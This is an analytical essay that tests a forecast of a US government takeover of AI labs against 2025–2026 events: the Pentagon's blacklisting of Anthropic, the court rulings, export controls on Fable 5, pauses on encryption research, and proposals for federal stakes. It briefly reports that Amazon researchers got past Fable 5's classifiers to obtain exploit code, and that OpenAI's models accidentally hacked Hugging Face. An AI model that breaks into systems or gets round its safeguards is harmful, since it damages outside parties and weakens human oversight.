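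In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two of them. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every AI contract. Days earlier, the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon claimed that Anthropic had raised concerns about this use with its partner Palantir, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that it had, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*.

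Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said he had many other vendors, and that they would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military, military contractors and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its limits.

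Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). He argued that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without human involvement. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He called the Pentagon's two threats contradictory.

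On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) said that he had no legal authority to impose this ban, and that no government had publicly applied such a label to an American company before.

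OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. How much its terms differed from Anthropic's is disputed. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* called the two contracts substantially similar, which would mean the Pentagon had accepted from OpenAI roughly the terms it had refused from Anthropic. In a message to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". After the message leaked, he used *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) to apologize for its tone.

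Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company filed challenges in two courts on 9 March. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either law.

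| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Emergency decision | Blocked the government's actions on 26 March | Let the designation stand on 8 April |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September |

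In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The government's entire written justification was Michael's four-page memo, which he finished after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The government's lawyers later conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but she blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

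The D.C. Circuit majority held that Anthropic's motives did not matter under the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had no remote kill switch, but it shaped Claude's behavior whenever it trained a new version, and the military could not keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant the law to cover deliberate subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing limits on how customers use its product.

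The administration itself was divided. In early September, between the two rulings, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed its blacklisting of Anthropic despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse expects the court to grant the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). The court does not appear to have decided by early December, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems.

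The surviving ban is much narrower than the one Hegseth announced. Government lawyers had already told the San Francisco court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They also said the Pentagon designation at issue in that court would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary from the law firm Wiley.

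### Why the Pentagon chose exclusion

The Pentagon could have kept Claude in its systems on its own terms with an order under the Defense Production Act, if the courts had allowed it. Carrying out its other threat, exclusion, would have meant giving up Claude.

Rival suppliers made that loss bearable, but none of them was ready in February. Elon Musk's xAI had just agreed to bring its model into the military's classified systems, and the Pentagon was speeding up talks with OpenAI and Google. Claude was still the only model in those systems, and a defense official told Axios, referring to Anthropic, that "we need them and we need them now".

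The six-month phase-out covered most of this gap. Suppose Claude is worth *v* a month more to the military than the best alternative, and a rival needs *m* months to replace it. The military loses *vm* under an immediate ban, but only *v*(*m* − 6) with a six-month phase-out, or nothing if a rival is ready in time. The Pentagon should prefer exclusion whenever the drawbacks of compulsion, which include a court fight and perhaps the resignation of researchers, outweigh this loss. Fortune reported that the Pentagon had moved most of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models by mid-June, so *m* was probably not much more than six for those uses.

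The government was readiest to use force against Anthropic during the phase-out, when it still needed Claude and had no substitute. Trump wrote that if the company was not helpful during those months, he would use the "Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply. Amodei offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost for as long as necessary, so Trump never had to act on the threat.

The Pentagon could do without Claude because Anthropic had rivals, but that doesn't explain why it went so far beyond canceling a contract. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. They may also have avoided using the Defense Production Act because its legal reach was uncertain, although they showed little concern about legal risk when they announced a boycott that no statute authorized.

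Punishing one supplier by excluding it can also give the government influence over other labs. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. The majority's reasoning could apply to any lab, since every lab shapes its models through training. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). So far, the government's influence extends only to how the military may use the labs' models, not to what they train.

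### If there had been only one capable lab

Anthropic had been close to a sole supplier of frontier AI on classified networks. It was the first frontier lab there, in June 2024, and Claude still had no rival on them when Hegseth issued his ultimatum. The Pentagon accepted the two limits for most of that time, and Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, they had not affected a single mission. This suggests that a government with only one supplier will at first accept its terms, at least while they cause little trouble.

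Mythos, the model whose hacking abilities worried the White House in spring 2026, is a second, partial test. In April, weeks after the designation, Amodei discussed collaboration on Mythos with senior White House officials. Lin cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it. The Cairo Review mentions reports that the agency was looking for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Officials negotiated for something they especially wanted from Anthropic, but Anthropic was willing to provide it, so the episode does not show how they would have responded to a refusal.

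A refusal by a sole supplier during a major war would be much more dangerous for the lab. In the formula above, *m* could be several years, and a six-month phase-out would hardly reduce the loss. Officials could keep running the copies they already had, perhaps in breach of contract, because Anthropic cannot access a model once it is deployed. But they could not get the next version that way. To ensure that the next version met their needs, they would have to control its training, which would amount to operational control of the lab.

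The government could also run out of alternatives if several labs refused the same demand. This is more plausible because employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. If their employers had insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth would have had to compromise, do without the leading models or force a lab to comply. The forecast therefore depends on how many capable labs are willing to supply the military, and that number could fall to zero even in a competitive industry.

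### How investors reacted

Anthropic was still private in February, but traders on the website Ventuals could bet on its value through a perpetual future, a contract designed to track the company's value at its public offering. Astral Codex Ten reports that the implied value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion after the designation, then returned to $550 billion within a day or two. On the prediction market Polymarket, the chance that Anthropic would reach a valuation of $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%.

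The first fall was about 14%. If fear of a takeover explained the whole fall, and traders thought a takeover would destroy half of Anthropic's value to shareholders, then they had raised their estimate of the probability of a takeover by about 27 percentage points. The quick recovery would then mean that they soon lowered that estimate.

But most of the fall was probably a reaction to the government's ban on Anthropic. The threat to use the Defense Production Act had been public since 24 February, and the news on 27 February was that the government was dropping Anthropic rather than commandeering its model. Under Hegseth's broad version of the ban, Amazon and Microsoft might have had to stop renting Anthropic the computers that train and run Claude. Traders had less to fear once lawyers explained that the law did not allow so broad a ban, and a rush of new users may have offset some of the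 remaining damage. The price is also a poor measure of takeover risk because shareholders would expect compensation if the government took the company.

Anthropic's later rise in value is weak evidence for a similar reason. When government lawyers pointed out that its valuation had grown, Lin answered that her injunction had protected the company since March. Apart from the first few days, investors have therefore never had to value the company under the ban that Hegseth originally announced.

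### For the forecast or against it?

According to the Cairo Review, disputes like this one make nationalization plausible because a state that cannot do without a model will become less willing to accept a company's limits on it. It expects control to grow in stages, from reporting requirements to conditions on release to classified development, with outright nationalization only if those measures fail or a crisis intervenes. Much of what officials wrote fits this account. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations and insisted that the president, not "unelected tech executives", would decide the fate of the armed forces. His position resembles Aschenbrenner's argument that a chief executive should not command a decisive weapon. The appeals court's caution would also help a president who wanted to go further. When it refused to suspend the designation in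 April, the court weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

However, the government did not use compulsion, even though the circumstances were unusually favorable to it. Anthropic had refused in public, its model was the only one in classified systems, the military was about to fight in Iran, and the president was furious. The orders that he and Hegseth issued did not claim shares in Anthropic, seats on its board or a say over its training. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position and argues that a supplier of critical AI cannot reserve control over lawful military uses, but accepts that a company may decline the government's business.

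The dispute is therefore fairly strong evidence against a takeover while several labs compete for military contracts. Aschenbrenner's last premise requires officials to prefer a takeover to contracts, and in this case they found an easier way to get what they wanted. The dispute is much weaker evidence against a takeover if one lab is far ahead, because Hegseth could not have told that lab that he had many other vendors.

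## Sudden capability jumps as a trigger

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about the terms of a contract, not about anything new that Claude could do. Aschenbrenner expected the pressure for a takeover to come partly from frightening demonstrations of autonomous hacking or help with bioweapons. The Cairo Review also puts a dangerous new capability first among the events that could bring the government closer to running the labs, especially if the lab admits the model is unsafe to release. Its other triggers are an advance that officials learn about too late, the military's dependence on AI, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough.

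The demonstrations that alarmed officials in 2026 involved hacking or code-breaking. They test the part of the prediction about hacking, but they are a poor guide to how a government would react to a model that designed a virus.

### Mythos

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and showed that the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities without human help. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the program should prevent, such as reading private files. Anthropic gave access only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software, so that they could fix vulnerabilities in their programs before attackers found them.

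The Cairo Review argues that by holding the model back, Anthropic conceded the main premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. That is true, but holding it back also gave the government less reason to intervene.

While the White House tried to limit access to Mythos, the NSA was reportedly using it. Other governments wanted access too. On 1 June the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic to use Mythos, according to PPC Land.

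The US government also expanded its testing of new models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already had voluntary testing arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Cairo Review, the department announced that xAI, Google and Microsoft had joined them, but soon took the web page down. The Cairo Review attributes the removal to an unresolved debate about how to respond to Mythos.

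### A voluntary order

The Trump administration had treated government testing of AI as an obstacle to American dominance. In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that it seemed to be changing its mind. They suggested two ways to use the Defense Production Act. Labs could agree, under government supervision, not to deploy models with certain capabilities, and officials could survey the labs every quarter about their most capable models, including those used only internally.

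Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May, but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. The law firm King & Spalding, citing Politico, says that a May draft would have allowed a 90-day voluntary review of advanced models.

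The order he signed on 2 June, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets a developer give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the two sides choose together. Officials first develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be covered. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. Because the 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, the government may see it much earlier than the public does, although some news reports described the period as a review before public release.

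The order does not require participation. The relevant section states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, and the order does not invoke the Defense Production Act. The order also sets up a voluntary clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate on finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.

PPC Land notes that the review closely resembles the mandatory Biden-era review that Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The most alarming model so far led to a weaker rule than the one the US had before. Technology executives seem to have helped weaken the new rule, which fits the argument that the industry's political influence makes a government takeover less likely. Still, the order gave an intelligence agency a regular role in the release of commercial models.

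### Eighteen days of export controls

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

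The alarm reached the government through a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's business partners. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to a repost titled *Suspending Fable 5 access*.

The government then used export controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received the directive on 12 June, with no specific details of the security concern. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were abroad, in the US or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned that the export rules on foreigners inside the US could also apply to customers whose software automatically passes requests to a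 restricted model.

Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order with a clause rejecting mandatory preclearance. But the clause applied to only one section of the order and did not limit the Commerce Department's existing powers, so officials could promise not to license models and still take one off the market.

The capability that caused the alarm already existed. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the code that exploited one of them. Outside experts also objected. Steptoe, another law firm, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the controls on foreigners inside the US "just absurd". It also cites an open letter in which security leaders said the government had taken the best models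 away from defenders.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations (more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's 2026 article *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The June order had said that it did not require approval, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

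The government controlled the release for those 18 days and also influenced Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for government testing and research. Anthropic and the government had already spent weeks trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but that testing did not prevent the dispute.

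### An accidental hack

In July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was closer to Aschenbrenner's example than the Fable 5 case was, because the models broke into a real company without anyone intending it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that this and other breaches led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs on AI. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. The government does not appear to have restricted OpenAI's models in response.

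Allied intelligence agencies had warned in June that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems might be only months away. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes them advising boards and executives to prepare their organizations to keep working during an attack. The agencies were treating AI hacking as a problem for every organization with computers to defend, and a government takeover of a few labs would not solve that problem.

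### Weaknesses in encryption

Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and military communications by scrambling them in a way that should be mathematically too hard to reverse. In July Anthropic announced that its researchers had used Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They had also found a new way to attack simplified versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, and Anthropic described both publicly.

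It handled later discoveries very differently. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration and the labs had been talking in secret since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly out of fear that China might steal it.

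*NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes Reuters reporting that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November. News of a pause at OpenAI came out on 30 November. VandeHei was less sure that all the companies had complied.

On 2 December the NSA and two other cybersecurity offices announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current encryption. The offices said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on the same day the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption.

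Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI gave more details in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. The White House circulated the statement along with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who reminded the labs of their commitments in a voluntary accord from September. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the coordination.

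The two companies also argued against slowing down, citing cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that restraining legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A day later, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much stricter rules. These would require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work, give the agency a first look at significant findings, and limit commercial users' ability to search for weaknesses in encryption. Sam Altman also said the government wanted more oversight of this research, according to The News International's *US government seeks control over AI encryption research* (2026). Major companies and independent experts replied that such controls would harm national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*).

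As of 7 December, the NSA had only proposed these rules, but they would go further than anything the government did about Mythos or Fable 5. Those interventions concerned who could use a finished model, while a clearance requirement would let officials decide who may do a certain kind of research inside a private company. This resembles Aschenbrenner's picture of vetted researchers in a secure facility, though it would cover only one field, and the labs would still compete on everything else.

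VandeHei also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the NSA's unpublicized scrutiny to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, the government has more control over releases than the June order suggests. But he does not name the models or say whether their developers could have refused, so his report is weaker evidence than the published orders and statements.

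### Control by steps, or cooperation instead?

The table compares the official responses. Each delay runs from the model's launch or, for the last two rows, from the hack or discovery.

| Demonstration in 2026 | Capability shown | Official response | Delay | Outcome it moved toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Finding and exploiting software flaws without human help | Requests to limit access, then a voluntary review | Up to two months before the June order | Operational control, slightly |
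| Fable 5, June | Finding simple software flaws despite safeguards | Export controls, lifted after 18 days | Three days | Operational control, temporarily |
| Hugging Face hack, July | Breaking into a company by accident | Calls for curbs | No known order by early December | None |
| Cryptographic weaknesses, announced in December | Finding mathematical flaws in encryption now in use | Requests to pause research, a public warning and proposed clearances | Unknown, because the labs withheld the discovery dates | Operational control of one field of research |

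None of these events moved the US toward owning a lab or creating a single government project. This is evidence against the strongest version of the prediction, in which one alarming demonstration quickly leads to a takeover. Suppose one forecaster gives each demonstration a 50% chance of causing a takeover within four months, and another gives it 10%. Mythos and the Hugging Face hack are the best tests, because Fable 5 had much the same abilities as Mythos and the cryptographic discoveries are too recent. If the two tests are independent, the first forecaster would have given a 25% chance of no takeover after either, and the second 81%. The evidence favors the second forecaster by about three to one. This evidence counts less against Aschenbrenner, who expects officials to become alarmed over several years.

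A milder version of the prediction, in which demonstrations increase state control by steps, fits events better. Officials first tried to limit access to a model, then took one off the market, and later asked labs to stop a line of research. The Cairo Review expected the Fable 5 dispute to strengthen the case for formal review, because it showed that nobody had settled who decides whether a model is safe to release. The NSA's proposals fit that expectation. But some steps reduced state control. The draft order's 90 days became 30, and the government withdrew the export controls once Anthropic had changed its safeguards.

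Whether a lab cooperated explains the severity of the government's response better than the danger does. The government used its strongest legal measure against Fable 5 over flaws that much weaker models could find, after Anthropic had refused to pause the model. It only made requests about discoveries that might threaten encryption across the internet. The labs had reported those discoveries themselves and, by most accounts, stopped the work when officials asked.

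This supports the view that voluntary cooperation makes a takeover unnecessary. The government learned about the discoveries early, influenced what the public heard, and apparently got its pause without seizing anything or going to court. Owning the labs would have gained it little more.

However, the labs agreed to these requests after they had seen from Fable 5 what could happen if they refused. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public while investors knew the government might turn off its models again. A company in that position may comply with a request because it expects an order if it refuses, and its cooperation is then partly a form of operational control.

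The clearest test of whether the cooperation was voluntary would be how officials responded to a lab that refused the NSA's proposals on cryptography. The cooperation was largely voluntary if they let the lab continue, but the requests were closer to orders if they responded with export controls or a new law.

All the important discoveries so far also came from companies that chose to disclose them or from partners that reported them. Officials have not yet faced a lab that hid a dangerous capability, or dealt with an AI attack that shut down a power grid. Either would give them much less reason to rely on voluntary cooperation, and an attack with many victims could persuade Congress to grant powers it did not consider necessary after Mythos.

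## US federal AI policy from 2024 to 2026

The policies that officials planned in advance are a better guide to whether they want to run AGI development themselves than their improvised responses to Mythos, Fable 5 and the weaknesses in encryption. A congressional commission proposed a government-funded AGI program in November 2024, and the federal government has announced several large AI initiatives since then. Throughout this period, private companies have trained the leading models and private investors have paid for most of the work.

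| Step | Who builds | Who pays | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's AGI program, November 2024 (proposal only) | Companies under federal contracts | Congress | Unclear |
| Repeal of Executive Order 14110, January 2025 | Companies | Investors | Companies, with no duty to report |
| Stargate, January 2025 | OpenAI and its partners | Investors | The partners |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Companies | Mostly investors | Companies, except on government purchases |
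| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | National laboratories, with help from companies | Congress, plus partners | Department of Energy |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Companies | Companies, including the cost of audits | Companies, within voluntary commitments |

### A Manhattan Project on paper

Congressional leaders appoint the twelve members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission to advise them on China. The first recommendation in the commission's November 2024 report was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI before anyone else.

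The proposal looked more like defense contracting than the wartime Manhattan Project it was named after. Congress would give the executive branch money and authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The Pentagon would give the program a "DX" rating, the highest priority for government orders under the Defense Production Act. The commission did not propose merging the labs or say who would decide what they trained. It therefore recommended funding something like Aschenbrenner's joint venture, but without the government leadership he expects.

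Congress did not create the program. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who had promoted the idea, became an under secretary of state in the next administration. In December 2025 Congress addressed AGI in its annual defense policy law, but only by directing the Pentagon to form a steering committee on advanced AI. The committee's job is to work out how the military should evaluate, adopt and govern such systems, not to build one.

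### Fewer rules and more data centers

President Trump began by reducing the government's role. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, he revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which had required labs to report to the government on their largest training runs but had left them to decide what to train.

The next day Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate at the White House. OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX planned to spend $500 billion on data centers over four years. SoftBank was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations. Trump offered to use emergency declarations to help the companies get electricity. The government provided none of the money, which would be enough for a Manhattan Project, and got no say over the models OpenAI would train in the data centers.

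Most of the roughly 90 recommendations in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 were meant to help companies, for example through faster permits for data centers and support for exports. The plan called American dominance in AI a national security imperative, which is close to Aschenbrenner's premise, but it recommended that the government remove obstacles for the private sector.

The plan did prepare for more government control in an emergency. It recommended that the Pentagon sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to their computers during a major conflict. With these agreements, the military could get computing power in a war over Taiwan without a compulsory order. The plan also assigned CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers.

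The Genesis Mission of November 2025 is the only initiative in the table that the government runs itself. Trump ordered the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, and to demonstrate it on at least one scientific problem within 270 days. The order did not include funding, which only Congress can appropriate. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These frontier labs joined as partners while continuing to sell competing products. A later president could expand the mission into an AGI project more easily than start one from nothing, but the mission currently focuses on science and energy.

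### An accord without penalties

By September 2026, AI agents had broken into outside systems, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly warned that their products might threaten human survival. On 14 September, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. On 29 September, he gathered technology executives at the White House to sign a safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

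OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, signed the one-page accord. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). It also mentions possible future laws or regulations. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

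"Super Intelligence" here means AI of any kind. On the same day, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in official usage, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged. That morning Trump had unveiled America.gov, an AI-powered website for federal services. Under the new terminology, it is a government Super Intelligence project, but nobody would count it as the one Aschenbrenner predicted. Anyone who scores his forecast in 2028 will therefore have to judge programs by what they do rather than by their official names.

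In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups. Its leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Chairman Andrew Ferguson, government personnel director Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo justifying Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

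The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff but has no statutory authority or budget (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It could not merge two labs or pay for a data center, though it might recommend such steps. On 15 October it adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Counted from 15 October, the period ends on 12 February 2027.

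The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that each of the six companies would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and publish a plan for technical controls by 31 December. The companies also promised to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by then. The technical controls are supposed to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

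The accord therefore gives the government little direct control. A company hires its own auditor, and a bad audit does not entitle any official to stop a training run. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but declined to join, apparently without being punished, which suggests that the accord was voluntary for them. It may be less voluntary for Anthropic and OpenAI, because Ferguson's agency is investigating both companies and Anthropic has already faced export controls and a Pentagon ban. Both therefore have reasons to keep a promise to the Force, even though the Force itself cannot punish them.

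### The government as shareholder

The federal government has also acquired company shares, separately from these safety policies. In August 2025 it agreed to take 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid with $5.7 billion in grants that Intel had not yet received and $3.2 billion from a program to make secure chips for the military. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so the deal gave it little power over the company's decisions.

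By June 2026 the administration held various kinds of stakes in roughly 20 private companies, according to a Cato Institute estimate cited in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Taking stakes in AI labs seemed a natural next step. Altman had first suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025, and OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026.

On 2 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a much larger transfer. The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, distribute the gains and have seats on the companies' boards. Sanders also wanted the government to be able to block decisions that could harm Americans, Ma reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026).

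Three days later Trump told reporters that the public could become a partner in the AI companies. If Americans benefited from AI's success, he said, "they're going to like it better". On 10 June he said he would soon invite 12 to 15 executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", according to a New York Times report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). In July the press reported that OpenAI had proposed a 5% government stake. The Techdirt article describes this as an attempt to appease Trump and quotes CNBC's explanation that OpenAI wanted to defuse political pressure.

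The two proposals differ greatly in size. A 5% stake in OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from its March funding round, or about $125 per American. Half of Anthropic and OpenAI would be worth about $1.5 trillion at the late 2026 values given earlier, or about $4,400 per American. These are the values of the shares, not yearly payments. OpenAI projected a $14 billion loss for 2026 in internal documents, so it would have no profits to distribute for some time.

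The proposals also differ in how much power they would give the state. A 5% stake would give it very little. The Sanders bill might give it both ownership and operational control, depending on how the bill treated companies with unusual share structures. For example, half of Anthropic's ordinary shares would carry only about a quarter of the votes, so the founders could outvote the government with their special share unless the law gave officials extra powers.

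Sacks opposed a government stake and the reasoning behind it. He blamed AI executives for frightening the public with predictions of mass unemployment, and joked that he could almost support Sanders's bill as a "stupidity tax". But he warned that a government that owned and controlled AI could use it to spy on citizens, enforce political conformity and make public benefits conditional on approved behavior. He objected more to government control than to dividends, so a small stake without voting rights would largely address his concern.

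None of the main labs appears to have given the government shares by early December 2026, and Congress had not passed the Sanders bill. Anthropic's public offering has probably made a gift of shares harder to arrange. If Anthropic issued enough new shares to give the government 5%, its other shareholders would lose about $88 billion at the company's November market value, and some might sue.

The stated purpose of these proposals is to share AI's wealth and make the technology more popular. Aschenbrenner's argument does not predict intervention for these reasons, because he expects the state to step in to win a military contest and protect dangerous secrets. The two purposes can conflict, since a government that wants large dividends needs its companies to sell models widely, whereas a secret military project would sell few or none. Taking a stake might therefore make officials more reluctant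 to shut down a profitable model.

A federal stake in an AI lab could lead to control if the administration demanded special rights like those it has used at U.S. Steel. The Intel deal also had a security purpose, since some of the money came from a program for military chips. But a 5% federal stake in OpenAI would be weak evidence for Aschenbrenner's forecast, even if headlines called it nationalization.

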